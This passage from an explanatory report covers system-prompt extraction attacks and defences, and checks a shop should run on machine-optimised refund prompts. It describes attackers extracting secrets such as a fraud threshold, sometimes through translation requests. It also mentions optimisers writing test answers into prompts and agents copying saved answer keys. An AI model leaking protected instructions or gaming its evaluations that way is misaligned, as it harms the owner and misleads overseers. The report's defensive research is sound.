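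The 50 models that didn't reveal the code were tested heavily. One late phase, aimed mainly at the remaining models, took about 2,700 conversations and produced only one more success. Still, an attack the agent didn't try might work on them. Some of the models that revealed the code were also recent, including Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3.

Zoppi Serpa and colleagues attribute the leaks to how models receive text. System instructions and user messages arrive as one stream, and the model relies only on its training to determine which should take priority. Training can strengthen that priority but can't guarantee it.

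Their test closely matches the fraud threshold case, since both involve a short string and an order to protect it. It doesn't show whether a model would reveal the rest of its prompt. GPT-5-mini was among the 50 models that didn't reveal the code, but when Jawad and Brunel gave it a one-line instruction not to reveal or describe its prompt, it still paraphrased the prompt in response to polite requests 40% of the time.

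### Familiar wording

Liang and colleagues tested what makes a prompt leak, using 961 prompts and mostly small models. One factor was perplexity, or how unexpected a text is to a model. For a prompt $p$ of $N$ tokens, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(p)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log P(p_t\mid p_{<t})\Big)$$

where $P(p_t\mid p_{<t})$ is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens.

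Prompts with low perplexity tended to leak more, and those with perplexity above 50 leaked relatively little. Liang and colleagues suggest that familiar text is easier for a model to reproduce. But with Phi-1.5B, the smaller of the two models in this test, most prompts had low perplexity and rarely leaked. Familiar wording may help an attacker, but the model must also be able to repeat the prompt and comply with a request to do so.

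The paper's correlation coefficients, 0.89 for Phi-1.5B and 0.92 for Llama2-7B, measure how closely the perplexity of the recovered text follows that of the original. They do not measure the link between familiarity and leakage, which the paper describes as a strong correlation. The prompts also differed in subject, length and format, so perplexity may not have caused the difference in leakage.

### Length

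Attackers extracted longer prompts in full less often, but recovered more fragments of them. With Llama-2 7B, they recovered a run of twelve tokens from nearly every prompt in the longest group, where prompts averaged 663 tokens. Each length group contained only six prompts.

Prompt length affects extraction partly through arithmetic. If a model copies each token correctly with probability 0.999, it copies a 100-token prompt perfectly about 90% of the time and a 1,000-token prompt about 37% of the time. But a longer prompt also has more fragments that could leak. A 663-token prompt contains 652 different runs of twelve tokens, compared with five in a 16-token prompt, and reproducing any one of them counts as leaking a fragment.

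For the shop, the fragment measure overstates the danger of a long prompt. The fraudster wants the line with the threshold, but a reply that repeated only the advice about lost parcels would also count as a leak, though it would be useless to them.

*System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) compared two sets of short prompts with one set of longer prompts. It counted an extraction as successful if the embeddings of the prompt and the reply had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The table shows the results of the most successful of the three attacks in each case, with no defence.

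| Model | Short prompts, multilingual set | Short prompts, role set | Longer prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 99.0% | 98.0% | 93.0% |
| Falcon-3 | 95.2% | 85.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemma-2 | 87.8% | 83.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.5% | 40.9% | 80.0% |

On Llama-3, Falcon-3 and Gemma-2, the attacks obtained exact copies of short prompts more often than of long ones, which agrees with Liang and colleagues. By the similarity measure, however, the longer prompts leaked most on Gemma-2 and GPT-4.1. This may be partly because a copy of a long prompt can omit a sentence and still score above 0.9. The three sets of prompts also differ in style and subject, so the GPT-4.1 result doesn't show that length made the prompts easier to extract.

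### Why function descriptions came out whole

Many system prompts include descriptions of the tools a model can call, usually in JSON. Liang and colleagues compared these with ordinary instructions of similar length, between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Short fragments of both leaked about equally often, but attackers sometimes recovered a complete tool description and almost never a complete set of ordinary instructions.

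Liang and colleagues found this surprising, because function descriptions contain web addresses and generated keys that are hard to predict. Their "parallel translation" hypothesis fits the result better than their familiarity hypothesis, which doesn't obviously explain it. They examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the next one, in three successful extractions and three failures. In the successful ones, a few parts of the model linked each token of the prompt to the token that should come next in the copy. The model was apparently copying the prompt step by step, which doesn't require the text to be predictable.

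The comparison covers only six cases, and the researchers formatted the two kinds of text differently. They put the function descriptions in quotation marks, after a sentence explaining what they were, but did not put the ordinary instructions in quotation marks. The marks may have made it easier for the model to copy the description as a unit.

### What this implies for each kind of optimised prompt

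Applying these factors to optimised prompts is mostly inference, because neither Liang and colleagues nor Das and colleagues tested whether optimising a prompt affects how easily it can be extracted.

GEPA and similar optimisers have a language model write the prompt, so the wording is probably familiar to that model and perhaps to others, which suggests the prompt is more likely to leak. RIOT might be an exception because it picks the candidate with the highest perplexity. The specialised facts that GEPA adds, such as product names, could also raise perplexity in places.

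These prompts also tend to be long. A one-sentence prompt that grows into several headed sections should be harder to extract in full but easier to extract in part. If headings and numbered lists help a model copy text, as JSON seemed to, they would offset some of the protection from length, but nobody has shown that they help.

An opaque prompt from a token search should have very high perplexity, which suggests it would leak less. But most of the prompts in Liang and colleagues' study had a perplexity below 60, so the link between higher perplexity and less leakage may not extend to gibberish. Opaque prompts are often only five or ten tokens long, and short prompts are easier to copy whole. A model might turn the gibberish into normal words when repeating it, and the copy might then no longer work.

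A soft prompt has no wording to leak, but an attacker might still get the model to describe its instructions, or reconstruct them from its behaviour. Some direct evidence comes from Prompt Obfuscation, a defence that uses optimisation to replace a readable system prompt and that Yang and colleagues class as a soft prompt. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, attackers obtained exact copies of at most 4% of prompts protected this way, compared with 73% to 95% without protection. However, Prompt Obfuscation optimises prompts to be hard to extract. A soft prompt optimised for customer satisfaction might reveal more.

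### The missing comparison

A brief search found no study that compared leakage rates for matched human-written and optimised prompts. Jawad and Brunel's two sets of prompts were both synthetic, as was Das and colleagues' longer set, but without human-written equivalents, their leakage rates don't show whether having a model write the prompt affects leakage.

An experiment to settle the question would need several versions of each prompt, all with the same requirements:

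| Version | What it adds to the version above |
|---|---|
| A. A person's original prompt | (starting point) |
| B. The same prompt, extended by a person to the length of the optimised one | Length |
| C. A model's version of the same length, with no scoring or selection | A model's wording |
| D. An optimised prompt with its confidentiality instruction frozen | Selection by score |
| E. An optimised prompt in which that instruction can change | Possible loss of the instruction |

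Comparing A with E would show owners whether optimisation in its usual form increases the risk, and the steps between them would show why. Every version should contain its own random code, like the one Zoppi Serpa and colleagues used, so that the experimenters can measure exactly the leak of a particular secret. They should also score verbatim extraction, fragments and functional reconstruction separately.

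Attackers should get the same number of attempts at each version and be free to adapt to what they see, because a fixed list of attacks might suit one style of prompt. The experiment should cover more than one optimiser and several models, including some that kept the code.

An experiment comparing leakage before and after optimisation would need a fairly large number of prompts. Suppose that optimisation raises the leakage rate from 40% to 50%, with 20% of prompts leaking only in the optimised version and 10% only in the original. The experiment would need about 230 pairs of original and optimised prompts for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. An experiment with 30 prompts, the size of each of Jawad and Brunel's sets, would probably miss it.

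### When the optimiser drops the confidentiality instruction

If an optimiser deletes a prompt's confidentiality instruction because confidentiality doesn't affect the score, how much easier the prompt becomes to extract depends on the model. In Das and colleagues' tests, adding a safety instruction cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-4.1 from as much as 80% to zero. Against Gemma-2, it cut the highest success rate on longer prompts only from 89.4% to 74.5%. Deleting such an instruction could therefore expose a prompt on GPT-4.1 that had been safe from those attacks, while making much less difference on Gemma-2.

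*TRAP* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether a model can do its task without giving away private data, guards against this when optimising prompts. Its score weights task performance and privacy equally. Its optimiser must also keep explicit privacy instructions rather than turn them into vague principles, and must not add softening clauses such as "unless explicitly required". The shop's optimiser has neither safeguard.

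### Customers' data in the prompt

An optimiser can also add secrets to a prompt that its owner never put there. *DP-OPT* (2023) gives an example from DLN-1, an earlier optimiser that has a language model write instructions from training examples. On a film-review sentiment task, DLN-1 produced a fluent prompt that included three private training examples, copied exactly except for capitalisation.

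Some optimisers add examples deliberately. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) describes how SIMBA, a DSPy optimiser, either revises the instructions or adds successful input-output pairs to the prompt as demonstrations. If the refund assistant handled a complaint well, the customer's message, with their name and address, could become part of the prompt for every later conversation. Anyone who extracted that part would have that customer's details.

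DP-OPT limits this with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's record has little influence on the result. In its simplest form, the guarantee is

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

where $M$ is the optimiser, $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of data that differ in one record, $S$ is any set of possible prompts, and a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger protection. Let $S$ be all prompts that contain a particular customer's address. If the optimiser has almost no chance of producing the address without that customer's record, it has almost no chance of producing it with the record either.

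DP-OPT adds noise both when it writes candidate prompts and when it picks the best one. The choice of prompt needs protection too, because it can reveal something about the examples used to score the candidates.

The noise can cause drift. *DP-ES* (2026) reports that DP-OPT, which builds a prompt one token at a time, can drift from its template and can't undo a bad choice caused by noise. The paper's own method evolves whole prompts instead. Neither method would protect the fraud threshold, because differential privacy covers the training examples and the threshold is in the owner's original prompt.

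A simpler check is to reject prompts that copy the data. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) does this for reference answers and reports that fewer of them appeared verbatim in its prompts. That check was meant to stop the optimiser from giving away the answers to test questions, but the shop could use the same method to screen for customers' names and order numbers. It would miss a paraphrase that still identified someone.

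### A prompt worth stealing

Jawad and Brunel argue, citing other work, that valuable prompts attract thieves, and point to marketplaces where people sell good prompts. By this reasoning, an optimised prompt is at greater risk simply because it works better, but they don't measure whether better prompts attract more attacks.

Optimisation may add less to a prompt's value for a thief than it seems. Running GEPA can be cheap, so stealing the prompt may save little on computing. The examples and feedback used to optimise it are usually harder to obtain. A rival using a different model might also lose some of the benefit, because prompts often become less effective when moved between models. The fraudster, though, wants the rules, and an optimised prompt may contain more of them.

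If a prompt attracts more extraction attempts, the chance of a leak can rise even when each attempt is no more likely to succeed. For example, if each attempt independently has a 3% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 78%.

### Optimising against leaks

Jawad and Brunel used a prompt optimiser to reduce leakage. Their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization (PSM), leaves the original prompt unchanged and searches for a short block of text, called a shield, to add after it. A language model proposes five shields per round for up to ten rounds, using the scores of the best shields so far.

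To score a shield, PSM sends the protected model 50 extraction attempts. For each attempt $a$, it calculates $r_a$, the share of the prompt's tokens that appear in the reply in the same order. It then combines the results:

$$L=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{a} e^{\beta r_a},\qquad \text{fitness}=L+100\,\max(0,\,0.9-U)$$

The optimiser minimises fitness. With $\beta=10$, $L$ depends mainly on the attempts that recovered the most. $U$ measures how well the assistant answers ordinary questions compared with before, and the penalty applies if $U$ falls below 0.9.

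The table shows how often a judge model found a paraphrase of the system prompt in the reply. The tests covered 30 application-style system prompts and 59 published extraction attempts that PSM had not used in its search.

| Model | No defence | One-line instruction | Output filter | PSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 42% | 28% | 18% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59% | 51% | 3% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 11% | 5% | 4% |

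The output filter blocks any reply that contains five consecutive words from the prompt. It did slightly better than PSM on GPT-4.1-mini, but failed when attackers asked for replies in other languages, because a translation shares few exact phrases with the original. Under those attacks, leakage from GPT-4.1-mini was 48% with the filter and 6% with PSM.

This is good evidence that the objective matters. The kind of search that can delete a confidentiality instruction can also find a stronger one if its score penalises leakage. The evidence doesn't show what would happen if the search could also rewrite the rest of the prompt.

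The percentages are averages over attacks, so they can understate the risk. An average of 8% could mean that the same few prompts leak under every attack, or that every prompt leaks under a few attacks. In the second case, an attacker who tried all 59 attacks would always succeed. Yang and colleagues' rates are higher partly because they counted an application as leaking if any query worked.

PSM's leakage score is also a proxy metric. A reply that revealed only the £200 threshold would contain almost none of the prompt's tokens, so the score would barely change. To protect the threshold, the shop would have to test separately for that number, in digits and in words.

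Yang and colleagues compared seven defences and found that added instructions kept applications useful but gave limited protection, while output detection and soft prompts protected better but made applications less useful. Their own defence, AREA, adds an optimised soft prompt after the defensive instruction to keep the model's attention on that instruction. They report protection comparable to the best earlier methods, with over 33% better usability, but AREA requires access to the model's internals.

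AdvGuard, Nayan and colleagues' defence, looks for series of related messages that suggest an extraction attempt. It cut exact copies to 1% or less, but its full analysis starts only after 30 related messages. Until then, it relies on a detector that examines each message separately. In one set of tests, that detector alone caught 69% of attacks. Most of the attempts in Zoppi Serpa and colleagues' study needed just one message. More than half of the successful attempts involved a language other than English, whereas Nayan and colleagues tested only English.

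### Can the owner keep secrets out of the prompt?

OWASP, which publishes security guidance, says a system prompt "should not be considered a secret" (quoted in Zoppi Serpa et al.). If the prompt contains nothing confidential, it hardly matters whether optimisation makes it easier to extract.

This is the right answer for the fraud threshold, because the assistant doesn't need the figure. Ordinary software can compare each claim with £200 and send the larger ones to staff. Messages to the assistant then can't extract the figure, because it isn't in the prompt. The same goes for passwords and access keys, which Yang and colleagues found in 1.6% of the leaked prompts. One was a travel-planning application's key for a map service.

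Rules that the model has to apply are harder to move out of the prompt. Every leaked prompt in that study contained the application's working instructions. If an optimiser has taught the refund assistant to trust certain signs of honesty, the prompt must list those signs, and a fraudster who extracts it can read them. Checking the order database limits that damage, but a rival can still copy the instructions or reconstruct them from the assistant's replies.

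An optimiser can also put a secret back. If the shop removes the £200 threshold from the prompt but leaves it in the staff notes that accompany some of the training conversations, the optimiser may add it again, because GEPA's meta-prompt is designed to elicit this sort of specialised fact. The owner would have to remove the threshold from the optimiser's data as well.

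## Which checks should a new prompt pass before use?

Suppose the optimiser returns a new refund prompt with a higher satisfaction score than the old one. Before giving it to customers, the owner could take these steps:

1. List the instructions that must survive, and check how well the assistant follows them now.
2. Put those instructions where the optimiser can't edit them, or enforce them in code.
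3. Compare the new text with the original.
4. Test each constraint separately.
5. Score the prompt on hidden conversations, with an evaluator that the optimiser has never used.
6. Release it to a small share of customers first.
7. Keep the old version ready to restore.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares defences like these across weight training, selection among sampled outputs, and prompt optimisation. For prompts, it lists panels of judges, limits on the search, checks on edits and outputs, frozen test sets, and traps that reveal cheating. These defences address different problems, so a better judge doesn't remove the need to keep the answer key away from the assistant. The paper's comparison is a synthesis and doesn't measure how well any of them works. Other researchers have tested steps 4 and 5 experimentally, but the guidance on gradual release is only advice.

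### Listing and locking instructions

The owner should write the list in testable terms before optimising. "Be careful with refunds" is too vague to test. The shop's list might require the assistant to look up the order before promising a refund, never offer vouchers, and end with a decision in the format the payment system reads.

The existing prompt may already fail some of these tests. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad on prompts with several requirements that did not affect the score. One was to reply with a single JSON object and nothing else. Before any optimisation, the model broke this rule in over 90% of its answers to two sets of questions, mostly by wrapping the object in formatting marks. In a second set of runs, any answer that broke a rule scored zero. MIPROv2 started from a score near zero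 on those questions and returned the original prompt in all six runs, though Han and Kim did not establish why.

A program can lock an instruction by building the final prompt from two files and letting the optimiser edit only one. The optimiser still tests the whole prompt but can't delete or soften anything in the locked file. As with the frozen blocks in *SPLICE*, a new line in the editable file can still contradict the locked text.

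When a rule concerns an action, enforcing it in code is safer than relying on the prompt. The payment system can block any refund that lacks a completed order lookup, whatever the prompt contains. This protects the shop's money, but the assistant could still promise a refund that the system then blocks, so a separate test should check what the assistant promises.

Deleted instructions may be less common than the earlier arithmetic on repeated rewriting suggests. Han and Kim searched the optimised prompts for a key phrase from each requirement and found it in 61 of 63 cases. Their runs were short, with at most ten distinct prompts each, and a phrase search can't detect when another line weakens an instruction. But in 27 of those 61 cases, the model broke the requirement more often than before. Locking the wording would not have prevented this, because the main cause was that the new prompts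 led the model to reason at length before answering. On the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA, between 14% and 47% of responses hit the 200-token limit before reaching the answer.

### Reading the changes

The owner should compare the new prompt with the original, not just with the previous version. A distance limit can flag a large rewrite, but a person has to read the prompt to notice a missing "not" or a new voucher. If that person deletes a hack, the edited prompt is also new and needs the same tests.

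Wahi suggests asking whether each added rule would still be correct if every test case were replaced. Suppose the new prompt contains "refuse refunds after 30 days". The rule passes if 30 days is the shop's policy, but fails if the optimiser inferred the figure from three conversations that happened to involve old orders. The wording is the same in both cases, so the reader also needs the shop's policy.

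Software can run some of these checks. Wahi's system, PROCTOR, rejects a revision that makes too many edits, adds too many examples, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or changes the output format. A language model then reviews the text, but it can't overrule a rejection by these simple checks. Finally, PROCTOR reruns the training cases and undoes the revision if the pass rate has fallen.

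Wahi logged 13 rejections or reversals over about fifty iterations. In six of them, the revision had passed the simple checks and the reviewing model had approved it, and only running the prompt revealed that it lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

The 13 cases make the system look slightly better than it is. One is the placeholder prompt described earlier, which the automatic selection promoted and a person caught. Two more arose because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples per revision while the check allowed one. A log of rejections also can't show how many bad revisions got through.

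### How many tests are enough?

Each constraint needs test conversations designed to make the assistant break it. For the order check, these might include a customer in a hurry, a customer who claims that a colleague has already checked, and an order that isn't eligible. If the prompt still contains anything confidential, the tests should include extraction attempts. Random conversations are inefficient for this. If one in a hundred involves the fraud threshold, a random sample of 300 will contain only about three that do.

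If the assistant breaks a rule with probability $q$ in each test, and the tests are independent, it gets through $n$ tests without a violation with probability $(1-q)^n$. After $n$ clean tests, the 95% upper limit on $q$ is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$q_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The last two columns of the table assume prompts that break the rule 2% of the time.

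| Tests, all clean | 95% upper limit on the violation rate | Chance that one such prompt passes | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 55% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 36% | 99.99% |
| 149 | 2.0% | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.2% | 5% |

A prompt that passes thirty tests without a violation could still make an unchecked promise in nearly one conversation in ten. Fifty tests would catch a prompt with a 2% violation rate only about two times in three. If the optimiser submits 20 such prompts and the shop uses whichever one passes, the tests give almost no protection.

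An owner who picks one finalist before testing needs 149 clean tests to rule out a 2% failure rate. An owner who tests 20 candidates and accepts any that passes needs about 300 per candidate. The last column assumes the 20 results are independent. If all the candidates are tested on the same conversations, they will tend to pass or fail together, so the chance that at least one passes will be lower.

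The tests within a set must also be reasonably independent. Thirty rewordings of the same complaint provide much less evidence than thirty different complaints. Even a 1% limit allows ten unchecked promises in every thousand conversations like those in the tests.

Detecting a modest change in overall quality takes more conversations. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests 400 to 600 cases per version to detect a five-point difference in pass rate with 80% power. The usual formula gives figures that low only when pass rates are above about 90%. For a fall from 80% to 75%, it gives about 1,100 per version. Running both prompts on the same conversations reduces the number, to about 310 if their results differ on a tenth of them.

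For routine use, the same paper recommends a set of 50 to 200 cases, which is small enough to run after every change. A set this size can catch serious damage, such as Qwen's losses on the document job in Commey's experiment, but not a small decline.

### Why the final tests must stay hidden

An optimiser that receives the test conversations can write their answers into the prompt, as GEPA did with its lesson about one web server. The prompt would then pass the test without the assistant getting better at new cases.

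If the shop tries one candidate after another until one passes, the test becomes part of the search, even if it reports only a pass or fail. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes this point about overall scores that repeatedly influence which prompt survives or when the search stops. The shop therefore needs one set of conversations for everyday use and another that it uses only to test the finalist. If the finalist fails and the owner sends it back for more optimisation, the next finalist needs fresh conversations, and the used ones can join the everyday set.

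Wahi freezes a hidden set of cases at the start and releases only its overall pass rate. In his largest test, one optimisation run raised the pass rate by 11.1 percentage points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 on 19 hidden ones. He considers this the only result in his paper that supports a claim about generalisation. However, the gain on the hidden set is only two cases, and he reports that rerunning an unchanged suite typically moved the result by up to one case.

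The shop needs both hidden conversations and a new judge. If the original judge grades the hidden conversations, the results can show that the prompt has memorised its training examples, but the judge will still approve false promises. A new judge grading the old conversations may catch the false promises but miss the memorisation.

The best evaluator for the order check is probably an ordinary program that uses the assistant's log to check whether a lookup finished before the assistant granted the refund. A person or a second judge model still needs to assess tone and clarity. A panel of judges helps less if they all give higher scores to the same confident phrasing.

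Wahi also plants "canary" cases, whose official answers no honest assistant would give. In the shop, the official answer to a question about a late parcel might be an invented voucher code. An assistant that produces the code has probably found the answer key. In Wahi's tests, a case like this, included by accident, exposed the agents that were copying saved answers. The owner should treat a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof, and leave these cases out of the quality score.

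### Do acceptance tests improve the result?

The best evidence that they do comes from Moll, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*. Their agent works with simulated hospital records and has a small library of written skills. After each batch of tasks, a model proposes up to four edits to the library. GRASP tries each edit on up to 36 earlier tasks, half of which the agent had failed and half of which it had passed. It accepts an edit only if

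$$(F_c-F_0)-(R_c-R_0)>0\quad\text{and}\quad R_c\le R_0$$

Here $F$ counts repairs, the previously failed tasks that now succeed, and $R$ counts breakages, the previously passed tasks that now fail. The subscript $c$ refers to the edited library and $0$ to the current one. GRASP reruns the tasks with the current library because it may have changed since the agent first attempted them. The first condition requires more repairs than breakages, and the second allows no increase in breakages.

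With the model gpt-oss-120b, the agent completed 40.6% of test tasks without any skills and 88.8% with GRASP. When the system applied edits without this test, the agent completed 63.5% with four proposals per batch and 40.1% with one. When the system ran the tests but ignored their results, the agent completed between 67.2% and 70.8%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Removing only the second condition lowered the completion rate by 7 percentage points.

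Moll and colleagues then added the same acceptance test to five other methods. Scores rose by 1.6 to 15.0 points on familiar types of task, but changed by an average of −0.1 on new types. A prompt that passes on refund questions may therefore do no better on question types the tests left out.

These results are only partly relevant to the shop. GRASP makes single edits to a library, while a prompt optimiser may rewrite the whole prompt. GRASP's acceptance test also measures the same success that its edits are meant to improve, so the results don't show that such a test would protect an instruction the score ignores. *Regimes* (2026), which describes another self-improving system, has the same limitation. Changes go through static checks, a trial run and two rounds of scoring, the second on held-out examples, but the final step accepts any change that doesn't lower the held-out score, so deleting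 the line about the fraud threshold would pass.

Han and Kim tested a rule for requirements that the score didn't measure. It rejected any prompt that caused a net increase in violations of any requirement. On HotpotQA, it rejected all 21 optimised candidates and returned the original prompt in all nine runs. Accuracy stayed at about 19%, although the optimised prompts would have raised it to between 41% and 54%. In three runs, even the original prompt failed the rule when Han and Kim retested it as a candidate, because one or two answers had changed by chance.

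Most of the violations came from answers with no readable JSON object, which Han and Kim counted as breaking every content requirement. These answers accounted for 1,092 of the 1,110 new citation violations on HotpotQA. When Han and Kim raised the output limit from 200 tokens to 1,024, the unreadable answers disappeared, no content requirement got worse by more than about half a point, and accuracy rose to between 55% and 64%. They ran this analysis after seeing the results, and with only one model, but the pattern is clear enough to recommend reading the failures before discarding a prompt.

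The rule was still partly right. With a 200-token limit, many users would have received no answer, so those prompts were unfit for use until somebody changed the limit.

A less drastic option was to include the requirements in the optimiser's score. With GEPA, the share of replies in the exact format rose from 19.2% to 73.7%, while accuracy fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. The shop could similarly include broken rules in the score during the search, but it would still need separate final tests.

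### Gradual release and restoration

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends giving a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic, watching it for 24 to 48 hours, and restoring the old one if results get worse. The paper didn't test this advice, and the period is too short for a small shop. With 100 refund conversations a day, the trial would cover only 5 to 20 conversations. A prompt that breaks a rule in 2% of conversations would get through 20 without a violation about two times in three.

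Waiting for a set number of conversations makes more sense. At 10% of traffic, the shop would need about 15 days to reach 149. A gradual release can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for, such as a new kind of complaint, but only if somebody monitors the right things. Customers would again give higher ratings to false promises, so the shop should also count missing order lookups and promises that staff had to withdraw.

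A faulty prompt change can get past weeks of testing. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a hand-written instruction to the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, to make it less wordy. According to InfoQ (2026), weeks of internal testing had found no regressions, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality on two models. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. If the drop had been a fall in pass rate from 80% to 77%, detecting it reliably would have taken about 2,900 tests of each version. Anthropic also reports that the instruction lowered quality in combination with other prompt changes, so testing it alone might have missed the problem.

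To be able to restore an earlier prompt, the owner should save each version's wording with the model version, the output limit, the tool descriptions, the judge's prompt and the result for each test conversation. The owner should keep this copy outside the optimiser. The optimiser in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* records its versions, but once it has accepted an edit it no longer considers the original, so it can return a prompt worse than the one it started with.

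Restoring an earlier prompt doesn't withdraw a promise made to a customer or make a leaked threshold secret again. It also may not restore the old behaviour if the provider has retired the model it ran on.

### What the checks cost

Testing a prompt takes far more computation than writing it. In one of Wahi's runs, proposing and reviewing a revision took about 15,000 tokens, and running the evaluation took about 45 million. This is a good reason to start with the text checks, which take little computation. The whole cycle took only 14 minutes, however, so staff time would probably be a greater burden for the shop. Reading 300 transcripts at two minutes each takes ten hours. A program that checks the order log can do part of that work, but not the part that requires judgement.

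Strict limits also block improvements, as they did on HotpotQA. The shop doesn't need the same limit for every rule. It could accept a slight rise in clumsy wording, or have software remove harmless formatting marks, and still reject a prompt after one confirmed leak of the fraud threshold. The owner shouldn't dismiss a leak as noise just because it appears in only one of two identical tests.

Delaying a better prompt also causes errors. In the invented refund figures, the best prompt handled 86 out of 100 conversations correctly and the original handled 82. If the shop gives the best prompt to only 10% of customers for 15 days, it will mishandle about 54 conversations that it could have got right. But if it had immediately given every customer the prompt that promises refunds, it would have made about 150 false promises in the same period.
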